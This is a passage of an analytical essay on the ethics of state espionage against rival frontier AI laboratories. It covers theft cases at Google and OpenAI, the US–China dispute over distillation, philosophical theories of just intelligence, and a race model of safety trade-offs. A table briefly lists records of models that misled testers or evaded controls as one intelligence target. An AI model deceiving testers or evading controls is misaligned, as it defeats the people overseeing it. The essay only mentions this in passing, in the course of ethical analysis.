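# The Ethics of State Spying on Rivals' Frontier AI Development

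## What states want to learn about rival AI projects

Governments spy on rivals' artificial intelligence (AI) projects to learn how advanced they are, to take their technology, or to prepare to disrupt them. They care most about frontier projects, meaning models about as capable as the most advanced in existence and the laboratories that build them. Espionage means seeking information that its holder is trying to keep secret, so reading a company's published papers does not count. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, do nearly all the work at the frontier. In October 2024, the White House stated in *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) that advances at the frontier will soon have significant effects on national security and foreign policy, and American policy has rested on that premise since.

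Suppose one country's intelligence service suspects that a laboratory in another is a few months from a decisive advance, perhaps a model that can do most AI research without people. Analysts have read the laboratory's publications and studied satellite images of its buildings, but they still disagree. The ethical questions are whether the government may spy to settle the matter and, if so, whether it may target the laboratory's test results, its executives' conversations, the code, or the model itself. An agent with enough access to read the test results can often copy the rest, so a government that decides to spy must also decide what to leave alone.

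### How a frontier model comes about

A frontier AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces a response. Its response depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights start out more or less random. The developer's software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly in a way that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned a great deal about language and the world. Developers then train it further, rewarding good answers and correct solutions, until it can write software or carry out long tasks on a computer.

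Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town. Running the finished model takes far less computing power. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training. The weights are stored as data, and a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

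Distillation is a way to get some of a model's abilities without that file. A developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers, and trains another model to imitate them. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. The dispute between Washington and Beijing is about companies that do it to a competitor's model.

### What a service might look for, and why

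| Target | What it consists of | Why a government might want it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | The number, type and location of chips, and their power supply | It puts a rough ceiling on the next training run |
| Capabilities | Internal test results, above all for unreleased models | They show how far the rival has got, and in which fields |
| Plans | Release schedules, military contracts, leaders' intentions | They bear on what the rival will do with a lead |
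| Safety failures | Records of models that misled testers or evaded controls | An accident abroad could do harm at home |
| Methods | Training techniques, including those that failed | They can save months of research |
| Code | The software that runs training across thousands of chips | It shortens the building of a similar system |
| Weights | The finished model | They replace the training run altogether |

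A government may spy on a rival's AI project for three purposes. Assessment means learning what the rival can do or intends, so that the government can make better decisions. Acquisition means obtaining weights, code or methods for the government's own use. Preparing disruption means finding out how the project could be slowed or broken, and perhaps securing access for later use. Carrying out the disruption would often be covert action, which in US law means influencing conditions abroad while hiding the government's role.

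Information in one row of the table can serve more than one purpose. The location of a data centre helps an analyst estimate the next training run, but it would also help a saboteur. Methods are even harder to assign to a single purpose. To judge whether a rival's reported breakthrough is real, an analyst has to understand roughly how it works, which the government's own laboratories would also like to know. Assessment can therefore turn into acquisition without any further spying if the analyst's report is passed to those laboratories. A laboratory that finds an intruder in its network has even more trouble telling these purposes apart, because it has to guess what the intruder came for.

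The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a reasoning model in early 2025 shows why states want to assess rival AI projects. According to The Washington Times (2025), before OpenAI released its own first reasoning model, it told senior US officials that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up after five months, so the estimate was about right, but Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said the company had not expected the first laboratory to catch up to be Chinese. She called the moment jarring for the government too. Better intelligence on DeepSeek might have helped officials know where to look, though it would hardly have changed how long the lead lasted.

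States can assess a good deal about rival AI projects without espionage. The Washington Times described a June 2025 study by Strider, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on technology and national security. The study listed the addresses, operating status, computing capacity and main stakeholders of 207 Chinese AI data centres. If private researchers can publish that much, an intelligence service that wants to break into something needs to explain what it still lacks. It probably lacks the results, plans and methods inside the buildings, which satellites cannot photograph.

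### Why AI is an awkward target

Cold War spies who targeted missile programmes mostly went after soldiers, ministries and state design bureaus. Frontier AI is largely developed by private firms, whose engineers are civilians who may have no dealings with any army. The firms' servers hold customers' conversations alongside the research, so an intrusion aimed at the research can easily reach the conversations too.

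The firms also have to defend themselves against espionage, and they have hired former intelligence staff to help. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on a Financial Times investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and has a former head of the National Security Agency on its board. Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. It wrote in a securities filing that people using false identities have applied to work there, and warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. These precautions make the laboratories look somewhat more like defence establishments, but their engineers are still civilians and their property still belongs to shareholders.

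Civil and military uses of AI are hard to separate. The Strider study singled out an underwater computing centre off Hainan, built to support DeepSeek-based assistants that can handle about 7,000 conversations a second. It found that the project's main stakeholders have ties to Chinese military, defence and government bodies, although the assistants appear to be for customer service. An intelligence service that wanted to learn about the military side would have to look at the same machines that serve the civilian one. The same is true of an American laboratory that sells one model to both hospitals and the Pentagon.

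A spy who copies model weights or code leaves the originals in place, so the victim may never notice, as they would if a prototype aircraft were stolen. No later apology or treaty can undo the copying. Methods are even easier to take, because an engineer can remember one and an executive can give one away in a meeting.

### Cases against American laboratories

The public record of such spying is lopsided, because states publicise espionage against them and hide their own. Nearly everything known in detail concerns attempts to spy on American companies, because American prosecutors file charges in open court, agencies issue advisories and Congress holds hearings. The record is therefore weak evidence of which states spy most. It also overrepresents clumsy spying, since undetected thefts don't lead to court cases.

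Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The files concerned the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains large models. A Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered to make him chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, telling prospective backers that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Some of what he took had obvious commercial value. Reuters (2026) reports in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* that it included chip designs meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft.

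In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* that he had stolen the secrets for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage counts, even though the legal bar was low. Chhabria had ruled earlier, as Courthouse News reported, that the statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Prosecutors had to prove only that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge found that no rational jury could conclude this beyond reasonable doubt for the period from May 2022 to April 2023. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic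 espionage by US judge* (2026), he also said that nothing at trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Ding did apply to a Chinese government-backed talent programme, but after that period, later in 2023.

The theft convictions stand, and in September Chhabria sentenced Ding to about a year in prison. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. Beijing replied that China's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets, AP reported in *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). One of the five, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denied having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times in *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). On the evidence so far, an employee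 stole from his employer to build a business, and no one has shown that a state directed him.

The OpenAI case began with stronger hints of a foreign government and has followed a similar path. On 30 September 2026, the company found a recording device hidden in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer and Saudi national, on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The attorney general, Todd Blanche, called it an attempt to steal sensitive communications and spoke of a serious threat to national security. The narrower charge, intercepting oral communications, carries up to five years in prison.

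Prosecutors then cited his connections to argue that he should stay in custody. They alleged, as reported in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and baby's tickets out of the country. They wrote that he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. His lawyers pointed out that he was working towards American citizenship and had a naturalisation interview in November.

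By late November the prosecutors had told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying, according to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*, that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". But at the same hearing a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one device, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer told Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, that he looks forward to defending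 the case. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. So far, no court has established that he committed a crime or that any state backed him.

Whatever the outcome, the suspicion fell on Saudi Arabia, a partner of the United States. Its state-backed AI firm, Humain, invested $3 billion in Elon Musk's xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired it. Partner states can also want a laboratory's secrets. In an earlier case, an American jury in 2022 convicted a former Twitter employee of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform.

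### The quarrel over distillation

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused them of drawing billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, from Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies said DeepSeek had used all four families to train models including R1, its early 2025 reasoning model, and that Moonshot had used Claude Fable to train its Kimi K3, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had made a similar accusation in April. He warned that this practice, known as distillation, lets a company sell comparable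 abilities for a fraction of the cost and strip out safeguards, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*.

The agencies describe companies that bought subscriptions in bulk and sent requests by several routes, in breach of the American developers' terms of use. They don't describe anyone breaking into a laboratory or copying weights. Distillation fits the definition of espionage loosely at best, because an AI company sells its model's answers to anyone who pays, though it tries to stop customers from using them to train competing models. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, as Intelligence Community News noted in *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, but they object to the scale and purpose of these campaigns.

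According to the advisory that AP quoted in *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This wording does not mean that the government directed them, and "likely" leaves some doubt about whether it knew. A government that knowingly lets its companies copy a foreign product may deserve blame for tolerating the practice, but treating it as state espionage would require evidence that officials ordered the copying, paid for it or used the results.

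China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral technique used across the industry. It also said that American developers have themselves disclosed using it extensively on Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

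The charge of a double standard has some force. Engadget noted that Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models, and xAI's Grok is among the supposed victims in the advisory. But Chinese developers often publish their weights for anyone to use, and learning from a released model differs from getting around another maker's restrictions. Neither government has given outsiders the information they would need to check how much copying took place or how much it contributed to later models.

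Former officials had by then told Congress that the problem went well beyond distillation. At a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July 2026, they testified that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Such testimony is evidence of what experienced people believe, and they may know of classified cases, but it is no substitute for a case that others can examine.

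### What the United States says about its own collection

No American or allied intelligence service has publicly acknowledged an operation against a Chinese AI laboratory, but the public can read the tasking, the instructions that tell services what to look for. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to review the country's intelligence priorities in light of foreign efforts against American AI, according to R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Implications of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*. This is a defensive task, meant to identify who is trying to steal from American laboratories.

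The Trump administration went further the following summer, when the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that agencies collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications. The recommendation covers rival laboratories whether or not they have done anything to American ones. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the Department of Energy, the National Security Council and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, would help assess these projects.

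The United States openly intends to gather intelligence on projects like DeepSeek's, while its prosecutors and agencies condemn foreign efforts to obtain technology from Google and OpenAI. These positions are consistent only if the purpose of the spying makes a moral difference. American officials could say that they want to understand Chinese models, while thieves want to own American ones. That defence is harder to take on trust because the plan opens with President Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and a report on a rival's methods would help a government seeking dominance as well as one that only wanted to avoid surprise.

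## When spying is morally justified

American policy assumes that a good enough purpose can justify spying, but Immanuel Kant believed that nothing could justify it. He called the use of spies an "infernal art" in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) and condemned it again in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797).

Kant's case against spying rests partly on his general ethics. He argued that deceiving people uses them as mere tools, because they cannot agree to a plan they do not know about. Spies work by deception, so on this view they wrong their targets however much good they do. Kant also thought that states that take up spying in wartime will continue it afterwards and destroy the trust on which any lasting peace depends.

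Some spying deceives nobody, though, such as photographing a data centre from orbit. Deception also does not always wrong the person deceived. The Oxford philosopher Cécile Fabre (2024), in *Espionage, Ethics, and Law*, argues that fighters who are planning an attack have forfeited their right not to be deceived by an agent who befriends them.

Refusing to spy can also lead to deaths. According to All Souls College, Oxford, the Chinese strategist Sun Tzu held that a ruler owes it to soldiers and citizens to spy on the enemy to reduce the toll of war. Tony Pfaff's *Bungee Jumping off the Moral Highground* gives an American example. As Secretary of State, Henry Stimson closed his department's codebreaking office in 1929 on the grounds that gentlemen do not read each other's mail. As Secretary of War, he later ordered the revival of American codebreaking. Pfaff partly blames the closure for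 the surprise at Pearl Harbor. That attributes a lot to one decision made twelve years earlier, but the example of Stimson's change of mind doesn't depend on it.

### Consent and the rules of the game

Pfaff, who wrote as a US Army major, tried to reconcile Kant's principle with spying. He points out that people can use one another without disrespect. Students use their teachers, and employers use their staff, in ways that come with the roles those people chose. Football players likewise accept that their opponents will try to fool them. Pfaff argues that a state that hides information important to another country's security knowingly puts that country's citizens at risk, which amounts to a low-level act of aggression. In his view, officials who hold such secrets have therefore joined the contest and cannot complain if a foreign agent tricks them.

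The expectations have to be reasonable, which for Pfaff means that everyone could act on them without destroying the activity. For example, soldiers who wave a white flag in order to shoot their captors make it harder for anyone to surrender. Pfaff also thinks it wrong to spy on a country that gives no sign of posing a threat, and self-defeating to deceive allies. Even in a hostile country, only some people are fair targets, including intelligence officers, scientists in weapons laboratories and legislators who oversee military operations. Cancer researchers, postmen and the families of people with secrets are not fair targets.

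Pfaff made a similar case with Jeffrey Tiel, and *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics* gives the standard reply that hypothetical consent is not actual consent. A person who walks home through a dangerous district may expect to meet a robber, but has not agreed to be robbed. Pfaff could answer that officials with dangerous secrets are endangering other people, whereas the pedestrian is only walking home. That is a good answer, but it justifies spying by the danger to others rather than by consent.

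### Tests borrowed from war

Michael Quinlan, a former head of the civil service at Britain's Ministry of Defence, adapted the ethics of war to spying. Auten's *Just Intelligence Just Surveillance the Least Intrusive Standard* credits him with coining two terms in a 2005 lecture: *jus ad intelligentiam*, for when a state may spy, and *jus in intelligentia*, for how it may do so. David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, developed the approach with the scholar Mark Phythian in *Principled Spying* (2018).

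The justification starts from a state's duty to protect its people, which sometimes requires acts that would ordinarily be wrong. Quinlan, quoted in *Intelligence and the just war tradition*, wrote that intelligence work unavoidably involves "something that is seriously contrary to the moral rules" of most human activity. Soldiers are in the same position, and spies should accept limits similar to those philosophers have spent centuries working out for soldiers. They need a just cause, right intentions and the approval of a legitimate authority. They must use the least intrusive method that will do the job, keep the harm in proportion to the good (proportionality), and distinguish legitimate targets from people who have done nothing to justify being harmed (discrimination). Omand particularly stresses authority, because a recorded approval lets legislators and courts ask later who allowed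 an operation and why.

Some of the tests carry over from war to spying better than others. States should fight only as a last resort, but they gather intelligence so that they can avoid fighting. *Rethinking the Just Intelligence Theory of National Security Intelligence Collection and Analysis* gives this mismatch as one reason to think the theory inadequate. Scherf (2026), in *Responsible Peacemakers*, goes further and calls the theory circular when services apply it to human sources. A service must know that someone is a legitimate target before it spies on him, but it often has to spy on him to find out. Philosophers have suggested relying on existing evidence, or starting with mild methods and escalating to harsher ones. Scherf replies that both proposals presuppose the intelligence the service is trying to get.

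Scherf's argument seems too hasty. Police officers face the same problem and manage it tolerably well, since they need much less evidence to look up a public record than to search a house. If an intelligence service starts with published material, it can begin gathering the evidence it needs to justify more intrusive methods without having spied on anybody. Scherf's point about proportionality is stronger. Most peacetime collection concerns threats that may never materialise, and it is hard to weigh a definite intrusion against a merely possible harm.

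### Fabre's defence from rights

Fabre sets out the fullest philosophical defence of spying in *Spying through a Glass Darkly* (2022). She holds that spying is permissible only to prevent violations of fundamental moral rights, meaning rights to the freedoms and resources people need for a flourishing life. It must also be necessary, likely to work and proportionate. When all these conditions hold, a government may even have a duty to spy.

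Her argument rests on an account of when people may harm others. People normally have a right not to be deceived or have their secrets taken. They can lose it by unjustifiably contributing to, or failing to prevent, a violation of someone's fundamental rights. Philosophers call people who have lost a right in this way liable. A government may also harm people who are not liable, if the harm is a side effect of pursuing a just end or if the end is weighty enough to override their rights. Governments can't protect people's rights without knowing what threatens those rights, and those who pose the threats rarely disclose this information.

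These conditions rule out spying to prepare an aggressive war or simply to enrich the state. As the reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes, Fabre accepts that much of what intelligence agencies now do may well fail her test. She also allows for what she calls second-best justification. A state planning an unjust attack should not spy for that purpose, but if it is going to attack anyway, it should find out which buildings are full of civilians. The reviewer doubts that governments set on aggression will often take such care.

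Omand objected that an intelligence service can't wait for a rights violation to happen before it acts. In reply, Fabre distinguished justification by the facts from justification by the evidence. Suppose a government spies on a foreign company because it has reliable reports that the company is helping an army plan a massacre. If the reports are true, the facts justify the spying. If they turn out to be false, the facts never justified it, but the evidence did at the time, and the officials who approved the operation acted as they should have. Spies don't yet know what they are trying to find out, so evidence is usually all they have to go on.

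When discussing bulk data in her book, Fabre said that a service's grounds for suspicion must come from open sources. She now thinks this was a mistake, because an ally or an informant may supply good grounds in secret. She is tentatively inclined to let a service act even on a tip that an ally obtained by sexual blackmail, if other sources support it. Accepting such tips would make a first intrusion easier to justify, and it would reward the ally for methods that the service would refuse to use itself.

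Fabre argues that a government can owe it to its own citizens to spy, and also to its own officials and to innocent people in the rival state whom it might otherwise harm by mistake. It owes this to officials because a person who does something terrible in ignorance has suffered a moral injury. She imagines drone operators who believe that killing civilians is wrong. Their leaders decide to gather no intelligence about the area below, knowing that the operators will kill scores of innocent people as a result. The leaders wrong both the dead and the operators. A minister deciding whether to cripple a foreign AI company with sanctions is in a similar position to the operators if nobody has tried to find out what the company is doing. The duty to spy in such cases implies a duty to build an intelligence service beforehand.

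The reviewer worries that people applying a rights-based theory could stretch the term "national security". Fabre counts a community's basic mode of life as part of its security, but many white Australians once regarded the White Australia policy, which restricted non-white immigration until 1973, as part of theirs. Omand worries about the officer in the field, who can't tell whether her superiors will use the information justly. Fabre advises her to compare the risks and go ahead if, on the evidence, holding back would endanger more lives than proceeding would. The lawyer Steven Ratner objects that international law leaves states equally free to spy whatever their ends, but Fabre is describing what states ought to do, which may differ from what the law allows.

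### The quarrel over companies

Fabre says her theory allows spying on firms, which matters a great deal for frontier AI. She gives two examples in which a state called Green faces a hostile state called Blue. In the wartime example, Blue is an unjust aggressor and Green is losing. Weapons Inc. supplies Blue's forces with arms, and InfoSys Inc. supplies their computing. Fabre thinks Green may steal the firms' economic secrets, both to undermine them and to benefit from their research. In the peacetime example, a multinational called Energy Inc. maintains Green's civil nuclear reactors and turns out to have close ties to Blue's regime. Fabre thinks Green may spy on the firm to find out whether the reactors are safe.

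In *The Ethics of Economic Espionage*, Bellaby (2023) accepts the spying on Energy Inc. because Green's leaders want to be informed and the harm is limited to a loss of privacy. But he thinks the example is unrepresentative. In most known cases of economic espionage, he argues, governments wanted an advantage for their own firms or negotiators, and giving one side an advantage harms someone else.

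In his main counterexample, two states, Blue and Red, buy oil from the same supplier, which has a fixed amount to sell. Prices rise until both countries are in serious trouble. Blue steals information that lets it force the supplier to give it a lower price, and it takes a larger share of the oil. Blue's purpose is very good, since its people need fuel, but Red's people need it just as much and have done nothing to forfeit their claim to it.

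The harm also spreads beyond the firm. When a firm loses its competitive advantage through theft, its workers may lose their jobs, its investors their savings and its suppliers their orders. These people then have less to spend, which can reduce other people's incomes. Bellaby compares this to economic sanctions, which often hurt those with the least influence over their government. Even if the firm's managers deserve to have their secrets taken, their employees' neighbours do not deserve to lose income as a result. The size of these losses is an empirical question, but his argument requires only that they be foreseeable and fall on innocent people.

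Defenders of such spying might appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which permits an act with a foreseen bad effect if the agent neither intends that effect nor uses it as a means, and if the harm is proportionate to the good. Bellaby thinks the doctrine does not excuse the spying, because the theft succeeds only through the rival's loss, and that loss is at least as grave as the spying state's gain. He also rejects the defence that markets often hurt people anyway, because a government that subsidises its own firms lets others fail, whereas one that steals for them causes the failure. He compares this to medical care, where someone may pay for their own patients' treatment but may not steal the money from a person who will then be just as ill.

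The first half of Bellaby's case against double effect, his claim about means, is weaker than the second, which concerns proportionality. Fabre provides a useful test when she discusses how the British, during the Second World War, let German submarines sink some Allied ships rather than reveal that they had broken the Enigma code. She argues that the sailors' deaths were not a means to keeping the secret, because the deception would have worked equally well if an illness had killed the sailors just beforehand. By the same test, Red's suffering is not Blue's means, because Blue would still have its cheap supply if Red struck oil the next morning. Bellaby's oil case therefore has to rest on proportionality, and it can. His claim about means is much more convincing when a firm uses stolen designs to take a competitor's customers, because the firm's plan is to take those customers.

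In *Reply to Critics*, Fabre (2023) agrees that spying merely to give a firm an edge is wrong, as she had already said in the book. She concedes that the line between critical and non-critical cases is less sharp than she may have suggested. For cases in between, she says, a government must weigh the danger to its own people against the harm to firms only loosely connected with the threat. She also finds it hard to see how spying for advantage in a zero-sum contest, such as the one over oil, could avoid deliberately harming the innocent.

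She still defends spying in the Weapons Inc. case, because Green could use what it learns to develop better weapons and defend itself without attacking the infrastructure on which Blue's civilians depend. If research showed that even this did disproportionate harm, she would reject it, but she would then have to reject military espionage that did as much harm. Her claim that economic secrets are not morally special still stands. A government that may steal a general's plans to prevent a wrongful attack may, in principle, steal a company's for the same reason. Bellaby's criticism mostly limits what the government may do with stolen secrets, and both philosophers accept spying that only informs leaders about a grave danger. Spying for assessment is therefore much easier to justify than spying for acquisition.

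### A laboratory that means no harm

Weapons Inc. is an easy case because a missile's purpose is obvious. A harder case is a private company in a rival state that is close to automating AI research. Its staff hope to cure diseases and sell software, and none of them works for the army, but the state might requisition the model for war, or the company might lose control of it. A foreign intelligence service proposes to break into the company's network and read its internal test results.

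Kant would forbid spying on an AI company by posing as an authorised user, though he could hardly object to reading the company's papers. Pfaff discusses a closely parallel case in which a scientist invents a laser technique for surgery, and her government classifies it and starts turning it into a weapon against satellites. She does not work on the weapon. Pfaff concludes that foreign spies may deceive the government's weapons team but must leave the inventor alone, even though she is the easier target.

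That is difficult to apply to frontier AI, because an army that uses the civilian model may have no separate weapons team. Several heads of frontier companies have said publicly that their technology could endanger humanity. An executive who believes this and hides alarming test results knowingly holds a secret that bears on other people's safety. Such an executive comes close to Pfaff's description of a player in the game, unlike a junior engineer who keeps the chips running.

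The just-intelligence tests do not require anyone at the company to be guilty of anything before an operation begins. Scherf thinks the terms guilt and innocence fit the company's employees badly, since merely possessing information is not an offence. A minister would have to approve the operation, and the intelligence service would have to show that open sources could not answer the question. The principle of discrimination would still count against an operation that swept up customers' conversations.

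On Fabre's theory, the company's liability depends on its conduct. Managers are liable if they knowingly supply an army that is committing atrocities. They are probably also liable for failing to protect strangers if they recklessly skip precautions and expose them to grave danger. But if they take every reasonable care, they seem to have done nothing to lose any rights, however dangerous the model proves to be. An intelligence service could then justify the intrusion only as a way to protect something much more important than the staff's privacy. Reading a table of test results might meet that standard, since it does the staff little harm, but ruining the company or blackmailing an engineer would not.

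An uncertain future threat can be enough to justify some kinds of spying. Fabre's theory covers risks of rights violations as well as violations themselves, and she accepts that one may sometimes harm a person now to prevent a threat he might pose later. Pfaff forbids deceiving people just because there is a small chance that they are dangerous. These views are compatible if more intrusive spying requires stronger evidence. A small chance of catastrophe might justify looking at test results, but pressing a frightened employee for information should require strong evidence that the employee's own company is hiding something dangerous.

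The evidence must concern the particular company. Otherwise, even a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe would make every frontier laboratory a proper target for every government. A Chinese official could reason about OpenAI just as an American official reasons about DeepSeek, and both could be acting reasonably on the evidence available, even if only one is right about the facts. An American who justifies assessing Chinese laboratories by the danger they might pose has to accept that China may assess American ones on similar evidence.

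### Insiders, devices and suspects

An intelligence service that wants test results can recruit someone who has access to them. Pfaff sees nothing wrong in paying a willing source who holds threatening secrets. He would even allow blackmail over something the person really did, because he thinks people with dangerous secrets are obliged to keep themselves free of such risks. He would not allow inventing an offence or threatening the person's family. This permission covers only people already involved in national security work. It does not allow a service to deceive an ordinary engineer at a civilian laboratory, let alone blackmail one. Pfaff also holds that an agent may not forge credentials to get a job at an organisation that is not a legitimate target. The applicants with false identities whom Anthropic has reported would therefore be in the wrong unless their sponsors could first show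 that the company was a legitimate target.

Recruiters also take on duties to the people they recruit. Scherf recounts how Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, promised an agent safe passage abroad while knowing that the agency would leave him behind, and days later the agent was dead. Pfaff condemns treating agents as expendable, partly because agents who expect betrayal have good reason to betray the agency first. Fabre adds that it is easy to forbid sexual blackmail but much harder to judge whether a potential source understands the danger to himself and his family. An engineer who has never dealt with a spy is unlikely to know what happens to people a foreign service no longer needs.

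Some insiders come forward without any pressure. In November 1939 Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a scientist at Siemens, approached the British embassy in Oslo and handed over detailed information about Germany's military use of electronics. Nobody had authorised him, but Fabre thinks he was justified. His example could help justify the actions of an AI researcher who discovers that her employer is concealing a grave danger and tells a foreign government.

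But unlike Mayer, a researcher in a democracy can usually go to an honest regulator and a free press. She would need a reason to choose a foreign intelligence service instead, and she would struggle to justify handing over the model's weights when a warning would be enough. The service is less culpable than if it had recruited her, because it neither deceived nor pressured her. That changes if it asks her to go back for more, because it is then recruiting her.

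Fabre prefers that intelligence services use devices instead of human agents where they can. She argues that a service must use a hidden microphone if it would yield the same information as an agent in a terrorist leader's household, because an agent might be killed. Alex Leveringhaus (2023) strengthens her argument in *Technology in Espionage and Counterintelligence* by pointing out that violent groups test newcomers' loyalty, so an infiltrator, unlike a microphone, may have to hurt innocent people to avoid exposure.

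Leveringhaus also argues that once such devices are common, they rarely just replace human sources. They are so much easier to use that intelligence services deploy them where they would never have sent an agent. East German intelligence took great trouble to place Günter Guillaume beside the West German chancellor Willy Brandt, and might have failed. American intelligence could listen to Angela Merkel's phone with little more than a listening station on its embassy roof and, he estimates, hours or days of work. He suspects that easy spying also discourages cooperation, because governments that can steal one another's negotiating positions have less reason to bargain jointly. Fabre accepts much of this but doubts that one state can safely hold back while its enemies do not, and she suggests international agreement as an imperfect remedy.

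Fabre prefers devices to human sources because of the duty to spare people unnecessary harm, and in an AI laboratory that preference may not hold even in a single operation. An intruder in the network can reach far more than the test results, whereas a human source could report those and leave the rest alone. Because using a device exposes the company's customers, a government that took Fabre's reason seriously would have to weigh the harm to them as well as the harm spared to the source.

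Recruiting insiders harms people who have no contact with spies. Once employers know that a foreign service recruits among their staff, they start to suspect anyone from that country. The US Justice Department's China Initiative (2018–2022) began as a campaign against economic espionage and came to include many academics accused of failing to disclose ties to China. The department ended it after conceding that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

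Yu Xie and colleagues, in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), reported a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted as the programme was ending. Some 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and the survey can't show how many would have left. Even so, the fear clearly extended beyond the few whom prosecutors charged.

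Hardly any of these scientists had done anything to make themselves liable to harm. The government that profiles them is partly responsible for what happens to them. So is the government that spies, since it can foresee that recruiting one engineer will bring suspicion on thousands of others who share his nationality. Both governments should count that harm when they judge whether an operation, or a defence against one, is proportionate.

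## How knowing a rival's progress changes a race

Spying to assess a rival's progress may do little direct harm, but it may change how the spying government acts. Officials who learn that a rival is close behind may tell their own laboratories to hurry, and laboratories in a hurry test less. If an accident with frontier AI could hurt everyone, a fair test of proportionality has to count this extra risk among the harms of the spying.

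Economists and political scientists study this problem with mathematical models of races in which competitors can go faster by giving up some safety. Some of these models imply that competitors are safer when they know less about each other. The models are too simple to predict what a particular government will do, but they show what has to be true for ignorance to be safer.

### The simplest race

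*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

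Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster, whoever causes it, at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each can see how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety level s. The follower can overtake only by dropping its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so holding back is worth s(1 − e). The follower is indifferent when

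s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e.

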